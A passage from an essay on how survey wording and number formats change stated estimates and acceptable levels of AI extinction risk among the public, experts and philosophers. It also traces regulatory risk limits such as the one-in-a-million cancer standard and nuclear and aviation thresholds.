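A follow-up suggests that the examples at least partly explain the answers. When the institute removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several participants chose the lowest one remaining. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that these people might be badly calibrated, or might just be trying to say that the risk is very low. The second explanation fits the view of Kahneman and colleagues that people express an attitude on whatever scale they are given, so someone who means "hardly any" would pick the lowest option on the list.

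The examples may also have taught participants what small numbers mean. A person who puts the chance of extinction by AI at 2% and then learns about lightning can see that her figure is 6,000 times her lifetime risk of being killed by it. If she meant "very unlikely", she has good reason to revise her answer. The drop is therefore not a clean case of instability. But the new answers are not obviously better. One in 30 million makes extinction by AI a third as likely as a given newborn becoming president, and the superforecasters' median, 0.38%, is more than 100,000 times higher.

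Other answers from the same survey fit the percentages better. Williams, writing with the institute, reports that the graduates' median prediction for the year of human extinction was 2500. If that means an even chance of extinction by then, and the risk is the same every year, the chance by 2100 is about 11%. This is about twice the 5% they gave, but 1.6 million times the 1 in 15 million. They also predicted that only 9 billion more people would ever be born, which doesn't quite fit the 2500 date, because humanity would reach that number in the early 2090s at the present rate of about 130 million births a year. The institute did not collect their reasoning, and some may have pictured a single disaster and guessed a date for it.

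Although the levels fell sharply, the ratio between the two risks changed little. The median for AI was 40% of the median for extinction from all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. Ariely and colleagues found the same pattern in the prices of keyboards and wine.

All of these figures are risk estimates, and nobody in the survey said how much risk they would accept. Still, a person who names an acceptable-risk level has to use the same scale, and has even less to check the answer against, because an acceptable level has no true value. In the Australian survey, half refused a 1% risk and nearly all wanted the aviation standard of about 1 in 30 million, which is some reason to suspect a similar effect. By coincidence, the graduates' second set of answers also put the risk of extinction by AI at 1 in 30 million. Taken at face value, that risk is about the aviation standard, while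 the risk in their first set of answers is 600,000 times higher.

### Attempts to measure small probabilities better

People who give very different probabilities can mean similar things. Karger's example is Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. As he recalled it, a journalist asked her how likely AI was to cause human extinction, and she said she had to be an optimist. Asked whether that meant zero, she said perhaps 15%.

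*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) describes the institute's plans to study how people judge tiny probabilities. People tend to treat a tiny probability as zero, but give it too much weight when someone asks them to think about it, so asking changes the answer. The institute planned to test whether good forecasters, given incentives, could judge tiny probabilities consistently. It also planned to ask people whether a risk was higher or lower than a familiar one such as lightning, which is easier than producing a number. Morris notes that if forecasters cannot tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, some advocates of precaution would want governments to treat every forecast of 0.000001% as though it were a thousand times higher.

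By September 2024 the institute was running a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on events whose true probabilities are known, such as deaths from lightning, which lets researchers score each format for accuracy. Results from the first few hundred people suggested that some formats produced more accurate forecasts than others, but Karger was not sure the results would hold up. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), another study involving the institute, recruited 1,147 people for seven surveys. Everyone answered the same two sets of questions in the first and fifth surveys, with the formats reversed. The questions were about ordinary quantities, not rare disasters, but the design lets researchers compare the same person's answers in two formats.

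This research can show which format gives the most accurate estimates, but not which gives the most accurate acceptable-risk levels, since those have no correct answer to be compared with. At best, it could identify a format in which people demonstrably understand the numbers.

Many surveys of AI risk could not record very small estimates. In the questionnaire for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), people gave the likelihood of extinction from AI within a decade or two on a slider that started at zero and moved in steps of 1%. A person who believed the risk was one in a million had to choose between zero and a figure 10,000 times too high. Wide answer bands can similarly distort larger estimates. Audience members at a Harvard event chose between bands, and their median answer was 40–60%, ten times the median in a survey of AI researchers.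 *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists the bands among several reasons for the difference, though people who chose to attend a talk on the subject were probably worried already.

### Words, percentages and question order in 2023

Two polls by the research organisation Rethink Priorities show how much a population's answers can differ depending on whether people respond in words or in numbers. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults to rate the likelihood of extinction from AI on a verbal scale. It estimated that 9% of the population thought extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. The most common answer was "not at all likely".

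In June Rethink Priorities asked another 2,407 adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean was 26% and the median 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. Only 13% of people chose exactly zero, whereas 66% in the earlier poll had considered extinction not at all likely. The median implies that about 50% of people put the chance at 15% or more. Since 66% and 50% add up to 116%, at least 16% of the population must have held both views if opinion had not changed and the time period made no difference.

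Neither assumption is quite safe. The June question covered 77 years, and a longer period should raise the estimate. Respondents in June had also just read a statement, signed by prominent AI researchers and executives, that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. But the share who did not worry at all in daily life about harm from AI had barely changed, from 27% to 24%. Rethink Priorities warned that the percentages could be very sensitive to the wording and the response options, and that people who answer in probabilities may not understand what those probabilities imply.

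The June median was also more than seven times the college graduates' 2%, although both samples gave percentages for the same event by the same date. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and the samples differed in education and nationality, so such figures can change for reasons other than format.

Worry about AI was more stable. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov found that 46% of 20,810 American adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Critics objected that questions earlier in the survey, about AI overtaking human intelligence and about "profound risks to society and humanity", might have primed people. YouGov then polled 1,000 citizens with a revised survey, and 46% were again concerned. The revised survey first raised the possibility of extinction in general, listed AI among nine possible causes, let people say that extinction by AI was impossible,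 and moved the question about a pause in AI research later.

The wording of the pause question made little difference. YouGov randomly assigned people to one of three versions. Support for a six-month pause was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it mentioned technology leaders' fears, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply. The version with only the leaders' fears had received 69% in a poll a short time earlier, so support varied more between the two polls than among the three wordings. These results suggest that changing a question does not always change the answer. A yes-or-no question about a policy may measure a general attitude that rewording doesn't affect, whereas a question that asks for a number requires people to convert that attitude into units they rarely use.

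Some of the answers were still odd. Only 43% of the people in YouGov's second poll were concerned about the end of the human race in general, but 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. A specific cause is easier to picture. Rethink Priorities also pointed out that respondents could take "concerned" to mean that extinction was likely, that it would be terrible, or that they were anxious about it. When it asked about worry in daily life instead, 72% said they worried little or not at all.

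### The polls of autumn 2026

Concern is higher now. Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none. These verbal estimates are rough, because one person may call a 2% chance of extinction moderate and another may call it significant, especially as "significant" can describe the stakes as well as the odds.

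When the same people chose between two policies, 48% said that AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because of the benefits. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk, at least 15% of the sample must have seen one without backing a pause. Some of them may find the risk tolerable, while others may doubt that a pause would reduce it or fear that other countries would carry on. People with the same estimate of the danger apparently can want different policies. Supporters of the two main candidates in the 2024 presidential election were equally likely to call the danger almost certain, but 58% of Kamala Harris's voters wanted a pause, compared with 44% of Donald Trump's.

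In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. The Quinnipiac University Poll of 30 September offered four options on pace. Thirty per cent of respondents wanted companies to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% wanted them to slow down. Support for stopping was 18 points lower than support for a pause in the Politico poll two weeks earlier. Many people who choose a pause over carrying on as before would probably choose slowing down if a pollster offered it. The polls also differed in wording and sample, so the difference in options may not explain the whole gap.

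When Quinnipiac asked about making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86% were in favour and 9% were opposed. Quinnipiac did not say how long the delay would be or how much risk the standards would remove. Someone who would accept a 5% chance of catastrophe and someone who would accept none could both support such standards.

In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about 80% of respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But respondents rated each goal separately and never had to give up one for the other.

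| Subject of the question | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that AI could destroy humanity (The Express Tribune) | 63% at least moderate | Risk estimate, in words |
| AI as a possible threat to human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 73% concerned | Worry |
| AI models harming people on their own (CBS News) | Most people worried | Worry |
| Pausing or continuing (The Express Tribune) | 48% pause, 31% continue | Policy preference |
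| Pace of development (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 30% stop, 47% slow down | Policy preference |
| Safety standards that slow AI (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 86% in favour | Policy preference |
| Current speed of development (Ortutay and Sanders) | 64% too fast | Policy preference |
| Keeping AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders) | About 80% very or extremely important | Policy preference |

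The table gives no acceptable-risk levels, and it would be a mistake to infer them from these results. A person may want AI to slow down because she thinks catastrophe is likely, because she will accept only a very low risk, or because she is worried about her job.

### Nobody seems to have asked for a number

The Australian survey did measure tolerance, since it named a risk and a benefit, but it gave respondents the 1% figure instead of letting them choose one. No published survey appears to have asked the public to name the highest probability of an AI catastrophe they would accept.

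*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), from Oxford, combined a survey of experts with a public consultation. Participants generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that different decisions, such as whether to pause development or release a system, call for different thresholds. Possible measures included estimates of the probability and severity of harm. The findings help determine who should set thresholds and what kind to use, but not what level of risk is acceptable.

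*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) comes closer to measuring individual tolerance, though for a much milder harm. Respondents read about a plausible use of generative AI in legal disputes, rated how acceptable the risk was, and explained the trade-off behind their rating. They considered the danger moderately severe, with an average rating of 3.02 out of 5, and likely to affect many people. Ratings like these show which considerations make people more or less accepting, but a regulator cannot compare them with a forecaster's 2%.

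### A survey that would measure the instability

A survey could measure both the limit and its instability by randomly giving people different versions of one question. The harm, the benefit and the period would stay the same throughout. For example:

> Suppose governments could allow an AI system that would end climate change and give everyone 20 more years of life. There is some chance that within five years it would instead kill at least a tenth of the people in the world. What is the highest chance of this disaster that you would accept?

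People could write in a number or tick "I would not accept any chance". Before that, each person would say yes or no to a starting figure, with a note explaining that a computer had drawn it at random, so that nobody took it for expert advice. Four things would vary independently:

| Feature | One half of the sample | The other half | Should it affect the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | Percentage | "1 in X" | No |
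| Examples of known probabilities | None | Ten | No |
| Starting figure | 10% | One in ten million | No |
| If governments refuse | Life continues as now, without the benefits | A safe system brings the same benefits in ten years | Yes |

This makes 16 versions. With 1,600 people, 100 would see each version, but every comparison in the table would still use the whole sample, with 800 people on each side. Examples and starting figures would appear in each person's number format. Unlike the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, this design would show how much of any gap came from the format and how much from the examples.

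The simplest measure is the share of each half whose limit is at least 1%, at least one in 10,000, and at least one in a million. Averages would be misleading because a single answer of 50% would outweigh a thousand tiny ones. Shares also let researchers include people who refuse any risk, who should be counted in the total at every level. With 800 people in each half, the margin of error for a difference would be about 5 percentage points. That should be precise enough if limits shift even roughly as much as estimates do. A shift as large as the one in estimates of extinction by AI would turn a typical limit of 1% into one in 60 million.

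The last row of the table is a useful comparison, because people should accept less risk if they could get the same benefits safely in ten years. Suppose that this prospect cuts the share accepting a 1% risk by 20 percentage points, while changing the format shifts it by 3. The stated limits would then depend mainly on the stakes, and a regulator could take them fairly seriously. If the format had the larger effect instead, the answers would mostly reflect how the survey was designed. If the limits never changed under any version of the question, researchers would need follow-up questions to find out whether respondents were refusing on principle or were confused by the numbers.

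Two weeks later, half of the participants should answer the same version again and the other half should answer with the number format reversed, as in the surveys by Zhu and colleagues. The first group would show how much answers vary by chance, and any further change in the second group would be due to the format. Researchers could add a version that fixes the risk at 1% and asks how many extra years of life would justify it. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) used a similar reversal, asking some respondents for the probability of an event by a fixed date and others for the date at a fixed probability.

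Surveys should also ask all respondents how likely they think the disaster is, in the same number format as the highest risk they would accept. Half should give this estimate before stating their limit and half after. Suppose people who answer in percentages typically estimate the risk at 2% and accept 0.1%, while people who answer in odds typically estimate it at 1 in 30 million and accept 1 in 600 million. Neither the estimate nor the limit would be stable across formats, but both groups would consider AI 20 times too dangerous. A regulator could then rely on that shared judgment, but not on a comparison between the public's limit in one format and a forecaster's estimate in another.

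## Tests of the same effects on experts

Since the early 1980s, psychologists have given several professions the kinds of question that mislead students, and most of these professionals have done no better. A government that consults specialists instead of the public may therefore still get answers that depend on wording, even though doctors and AI researchers think about risk at work and many of them have studied statistics.

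### Doctors and forensic clinicians

McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with other illnesses to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many people out of 100 would be alive at each stage, and others read how many would be dead.

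| | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 alive, 10 dead | 100 alive, 0 dead |
| After one year | 68 alive, 32 dead | 77 alive, 23 dead |
| After five years | 34 alive, 66 dead | 22 alive, 78 dead |

Surgery was chosen by 84% of the physicians who read the survival figures and 50% of those who read the death figures, a difference of 34 percentage points. Across all three groups, the share preferring radiation was 18% with the survival figures and 44% with the death figures, a difference of 26 points. The framing therefore affected physicians at least as much as the other participants.

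This is closer to a test of acceptable risk than the disease problem is, because anyone who chooses surgery accepts a 10% chance of dying from the operation in return for raising their chance of being alive in five years by 12 percentage points. Five in six physicians chose surgery under one wording, and half did under the other.

Perneger and Agoritsas (2011), in *Doctors and Patients' Susceptibility to Framing Bias*, compared 1,431 doctors in Geneva with 1,121 people who had recently been in hospital. Everyone read about a trial in which a new drug saved more lives than an old one but caused more side effects. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four descriptions of the result.

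| Description of the result | Doctors who rated the new drug more effective | Patients who did |
|---|---|---|
| 96% survived, compared with 94% | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| 4% died, compared with 6% | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| Deaths fell by a third | 93.8% | 89.3% |
| All three | 69.8% | 71.2% |

None of the differences between doctors and patients was statistically significant. The third description gave readers less information because it left out the starting risk, and cutting a risk by a third matters far more when the risk is 6% than when it is 0.006%. The first two descriptions contain the same information, but doctors' answers to them still differed by 16 points. Doctors who saw all three descriptions answered much like those who saw only the one about deaths. The study measured how effective the drug seemed, not how many side effects people would tolerate for it.

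In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) measured tolerance for risk. They told experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists how likely a patient was to become violent after leaving hospital. When they gave the risk as a 20% chance, 21% of the clinicians refused to discharge him. When they wrote that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused. The change in format alone nearly doubled the share who judged the risk too high to accept. The researchers thought frequencies brought more frightening images to mind.

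In other experiments in the same series, clinicians estimated the risk themselves from summaries of real cases. They gave lower estimates when the answer scale distinguished more finely between small probabilities, and instruction in how to make such judgments did not remove the effect. Similarly, the college graduates' estimates of extinction may have collapsed because "1 in X" lets people give very small numbers, but the clinicians were estimating a risk they assess in their work.

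### Where experience helps

Experts do better in some settings. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), John List gave people at a sports memorabilia show one of two collectibles of similar value, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. If owning a thing doesn't change how much people like it, about half should want to swap. About 45% of dealers did, compared with about 23% of non-dealers. The non-dealers seem to have used the item they were given as their reference point, whereas dealers part with collectibles every day.

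Weather forecasters also do well, though at making accurate estimates rather than at holding steady preferences. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found in the 1970s that when American forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained about 30% of the time. Like the dealers, forecasters repeat the same task in the same units and soon learn the outcome.

The benefit seems to disappear when the task changes. In 2005 Michael Haigh and List gave traders from the Chicago Board of Trade an unfamiliar betting game, and whether results were shown one round at a time or several rounds together affected the traders more than it affected students. Estate agents get feedback too, but it is slow and hard to interpret because the asking price influences the sale price. In a 1987 study by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale, agents inspected a real house and received an information pack with either a high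 or a low asking price. The agents' valuations moved by 41% of the difference between the asking prices and business students' by 48%, yet few of the agents mentioned the asking price when they explained their valuations.

Experience can make framing effects larger. Valerie Reyna and colleagues reported in 2014 that American intelligence agents showed larger framing effects than students on 30 problems about risk, and were more confident in their answers. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts the larger effects because it holds that people rely more on the gist of a problem as they gain experience.

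Numeracy is not enough to prevent these effects either. In 1948 Malcolm Preston and Philip Baratta had people bid for chances to win in a game, and professors of mathematics, statistics and psychology overvalued small probabilities as students did.

AI researchers fare poorly by these standards. They learn quickly whether a model performs well on a test, but they get no feedback on forecasts of extinction, and few of them regularly work with probabilities as small as one in a million.

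### How wording changes AI researchers' answers

In 2022 AI Impacts, a research organisation, asked 149 people who publish at leading AI conferences how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. It asked another 162 how likely this was to happen because humans could not control advanced AI. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more probable. But the median answer was 10% for the second question and 5% for the first.

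Groups that small could have differed by chance, especially since 5% and 10% are both round numbers that people naturally choose. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 survey, which repeated both questions with many more people and added a version with a time limit. Every respondent also divided 100% among possible long-run effects, from extremely good to extremely bad, of AI that outperforms humans at every task.

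| What the researchers estimated in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because humans cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperforms humans at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

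The medians were again 5% for the question about "future AI advances" and 10% for the one about losing control of AI. The means differed by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Losing control of a machine is easier to picture than "future AI advances", and the detail may have made the outcome seem more likely. Similarly, more of YouGov's respondents worried about human extinction from nuclear weapons than about human extinction from any cause.

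The mean in the last row is unexpectedly the lowest of the four. "Extremely bad" covers more than extinction, and the question assumes highly capable AI, so the mean should be the highest unless researchers expect a weaker AI to cause extinction. People probably give a disaster less weight when they also have to assign probability to good outcomes.

These discrepancies are about twofold, but forecasts of when AI will overtake people vary more. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance for all tasks by 2047 and for all occupations by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they have been more than 60 years apart in all three surveys with published results. *When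 Will AI Exceed Human Performance? (2017)*, which reports the first survey, with 352 respondents, puts a 50% chance of full automation of labour 122 years away.

Differences other than the words "task" and "occupation" may have contributed to the gap. Researchers in the second group first estimated when four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, would be automated, and then named a job they thought would be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases could have made automation seem further off. Also, only the first group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

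In the journal version of the paper (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues add a third method. They took researchers' estimates of how far their own fields had progressed towards human-level performance and projected the same pace forwards. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations.

The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. Half of the researchers gave the probability that AI would reach a milestone by certain years, and the other half gave the years by which it would reach certain probabilities. The first group put a 50% chance of AI that could do every task 34 years away, while the second group put it 17 years away. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

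Other answers were stable. AI Impacts asked researchers whether society should give AI safety research more priority, using two versions of the question, one of which included reducing bias as an extra example of such research. The answers barely differed, and 70% of researchers wanted it to have more priority. Support for a pause in YouGov's poll was similarly stable. Experts, like the public, seem to give more stable answers about the direction of policy than about numbers.

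Some researchers object to the survey's questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he declined to take part because many questions came from an "existential-risk perspective" and some required people to assume that AI would one day outperform humans at everything. The results give little sign that this assumption inflated the answers, since the question that included it produced the lowest mean. His doubt that most respondents carried out a careful risk analysis is better supported, since nobody asked them to justify their figures.

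AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a different survey, which 4,260 researchers answered in the summer of 2024. Asked what one thing about AI worried them most, only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%. O’Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for asking for probabilities, which they think hides the variety of researchers' concerns.

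The two surveys are compatible, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which she regards as certain. But someone who read only the first survey would think AI researchers were preoccupied with extinction, when the second alone would suggest they hardly considered it. Both samples may also be skewed, since about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in 2023, and the other survey's final sample was about 4% of those invited.

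It is also unclear how far researchers count as experts on catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or professional experience in machine learning. Sixty-three per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Those least familiar with such ideas were the least concerned, although concern may also lead people to read about them. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both. The two views are compatible, but asking about only one could give a very different impression of expert opinion.

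### Would experts answer differently in odds?

College graduates' median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI fell 600,000-fold when they answered as "1 in X" after seeing examples. No wording change tested on AI researchers had nearly as large an effect. Grace and colleagues accepted that something similar might affect their respondents "at some scale", though they thought quantitative training might reduce it.

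Katja Grace is more sceptical in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods, published in October 2025. She argues that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001%, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they all meant minuscule probabilities. She knew of only one study that had found the effect. She also argues that if examples of rare events reliably lowered people's estimates, those who had thought most about the effects of AI should by now have come across such examples and given lower figures, but their figures were similar or slightly higher.

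The first of these arguments would apply equally to the graduates, whose medians weren't 0 or 1 either, yet their estimates collapsed in the second survey. The argument about people who have thought hard about AI is better, but they may not have compared its risk with that of lightning, and people who find the danger plausible have more reason to keep thinking about it.

Grace also found that researchers who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median as everyone else, 5%. As she points out, this shows that people with a special interest in the danger did not produce the overall median. But one would also expect the medians to match if 5% is simply the number people write when they mean "unlikely, but not negligible".

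Even a much weaker effect would matter. AI specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 3%. If changing the format affected them a thousand times less than it affected the graduates, their estimate would still fall 600-fold, to 1 in 20,000.

Superforecasters probably have the best chance of resisting these effects, because they practise with probabilities and are scored for accuracy. Morris describes planned tests of top forecasters, set partly in simulated worlds where the researchers would know the right answer. No one appears to have published a study in which superforecasters or AI researchers answered the same question about extinction in both formats.

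Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion in the tournament barely changed the views of specialists or superforecasters, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. But a person can remain convinced that AI is dangerous and still put the risk at 3% in one answer format and 1 in 20,000 in another.

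### The risks experts say they would take

Most of the well-known numbers from AI experts are estimates of risk, not levels of risk the experts would accept. For example, Field contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

In February 2023, while working on safety at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?* as the highest probability of an existential catastrophe that she would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own might be as high as 0.02. This number and the Australian figures measure different things.

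| | Aaronson | Australian 1% question | Australian aviation standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Existential catastrophe | AI catastrophe | Death on a commercial flight |
| Benefit | Answers to humanity's greatest questions | An end to climate change and 20 more years of life | None stated |
| Unit | A single gamble | A single gamble | One flight |
| Answer | Up to 2% | Half refused 1% | 1 in 30 million |

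Aaronson does not say what period his 2% limit covers or what happens if humanity declines the gamble. A 2% risk taken every year for a century would add up to 87%. If waiting would gain nothing, a 2% limit implies that the catastrophe would be 49 times as bad as the answers would be good. If humanity could get 90% of the benefit by waiting, the same values would give a limit of 0.2%.

Aaronson's essay also contains a much stricter figure. He asks whether curiosity shouldn't outweigh fear until chatbots do at least 0.001% of the harm that we accept from cars, power saws and toasters. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, so the threshold for cars alone would be about 12 deaths a year. His other figure, a 2% chance of killing everyone, amounts to 160 million deaths on average. The two can be reconciled, because the stricter figure is about when people should start to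 worry about existing products, and the other involves a far larger potential benefit. But it would be misleading to quote either as "the risk Aaronson accepts".

Some readers took Aaronson's 2% tolerance as an estimate of how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked him why it was so low. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson replied that he had never given that estimate, and that his answer depended heavily on how the question was phrased. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause in the coming century well above 2%, and expected AI to be involved somehow in any that occurred. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction at about 2%. This was the same number as his tolerance, which probably made it harder for readers to tell the two apart.

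Aaronson's estimate depends on the phrasing because the questions differ in meaning, so this isn't instability. But the phrasing does affect the verdict, since his estimate exceeds his tolerance if any catastrophe involving AI counts and about equals it if AI has to be a central cause. The relevant figure for deciding whether to go ahead would be the extra risk that AI brings, which neither phrasing quite captures. Aaronson favoured going ahead with extreme caution, but he also thought AI at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in ending it, a benefit that the Faust parameter leaves out.

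Nobody has tested whether he would still say 2% if the format or the starting figure were different. He confessed to the figure in a blog post and qualified it with "might", so it would be unfair to treat it as a considered limit.

### Expertise about facts and expertise about values

Experts can have good reason to accept more risk than the public without valuing anything differently. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of AI researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an official 2023 survey. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Someone who expects larger benefits should have a higher limit on acceptable risk. If the researchers are right about the benefits, telling the public about them could raise its limit too. Researchers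 may also know more about whether waiting would make AI safer.

Knowledge of AI does not settle how bad extinction would be compared with losing those benefits. A radiologist knows that 10 in 100 patients die from the operation, but she can't tell from that whether a particular patient should risk the next few months for a better chance of reaching the fifth year. When Grace and colleagues asked which pace of progress would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace than the current one and 38% a faster one. Some of that disagreement is surely about facts, but we can't tell how much from the survey. In a survey of 475 AAAI members cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% said they would put AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of the direct pursuit of human-level AI, but we don't know from this what they would find acceptable.

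If any profession has expertise about values, it is moral philosophy. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested professional philosophers on trolley problems, in which one person's death would save five others from a runaway trolley. Most people think it is permissible to divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, but wrong to push someone into its path. The order of the cases affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, such as the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect.

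For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. The cases included a version of the disease problem. Philosophers were as susceptible to framing and order as other academics, and the delay didn't help, so answering too quickly doesn't seem to explain the effects. Philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment were just as affected as those who had not. These puzzles are built to set intuitions against each other, so philosophers may well be steadier on questions where intuitions conflict less. But intuitions also conflict strongly over a gamble between ending disease and ending humanity.

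## Risk limits set by regulators and AI developers

Regulators can spend months setting a risk limit, publish their reasons and answer objections from the people it affects. The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested had none of these advantages, so official limits might be more stable than the answers people give in experiments.

### The origin of one in a million

*The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991) traced a widely used limit, a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer, to a food scare. Around Thanksgiving in 1959, Americans learned that cranberries might contain aminotriazole, a weedkiller suspected of causing cancer. The health department asked the National Cancer Institute which carcinogens were safe and in what amounts.

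Mantel and Bryan (1961) responded with a statistical method for calculating a "virtually safe" dose. The method needed a target risk, so they chose 1 in 100 million. They gave no derivation and called the choice arbitrary. Kelly reports that Mantel said they pulled the number out of a hat, though hers is the only account of the remark.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took up the method to regulate drug residues in meat. The law allowed farmers to give animals cancer-causing drugs only if no residue remained in the food, but FDA could not establish that every trace was gone. It therefore defined "no residue" as a concentration that posed an insignificant risk of cancer. *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings* recounts that in 1973 FDA proposed Mantel and Bryan's cut-off of 1 in 100 million for drugs such as DES, a synthetic hormone used to fatten cattle. In 1977 FDA settled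 on 1 in 1 million instead.

FDA's main argument was that a risk this small was "of insignificant public health concern". *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*, a 1985 article on the policy, adds that the agency calculated the risk on very conservative assumptions, so the true figure was probably lower. FDA also pointed out that the average American had a 1 in 4,000 chance of dying in a motor accident each year, but one in a million was a lifetime risk. Spread over 70 years, it is about 1 in 70 million a year, which makes motor accidents 17,500 times as dangerous as the meat, rather than 250 times. The comparison is therefore stronger than it looks, but it would have supported a limit of 1 in 100,000 almost as well, because it shows only that the risk is small.

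Many authorities later adopted one in a million as the risk limit for cleaning up hazardous waste. When Kelly asked agencies where the number came from, one replied, "You really shouldn't be asking these questions". She concluded that it had "no scientific or regulatory basis". That conclusion is a little unfair to FDA, which had published its reasons. It fits the agencies that borrowed the number better, because a reason for ignoring traces of a drug in beef does not automatically apply to a waste dump.

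### Limits for reactors, aircraft and rockets

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects risk limits from other industries and discusses how to set them for AI.

| Limit | Harm | Highest probability | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear industry, upper limit | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Plant-year |
| British nuclear industry, lower limit | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 1 million | Plant-year |
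| US aviation | Failure that prevents an aircraft from flying on and landing safely | 1 in 1 billion | Flight-hour |

British nuclear regulators treat a risk above an upper limit as unacceptable and one below a lower limit as "broadly acceptable". Between the limits, operators must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Fischhoff notes that Britain's Health and Safety Executive prefers the word "tolerable" for risks that people accept until a better trade-off becomes available.

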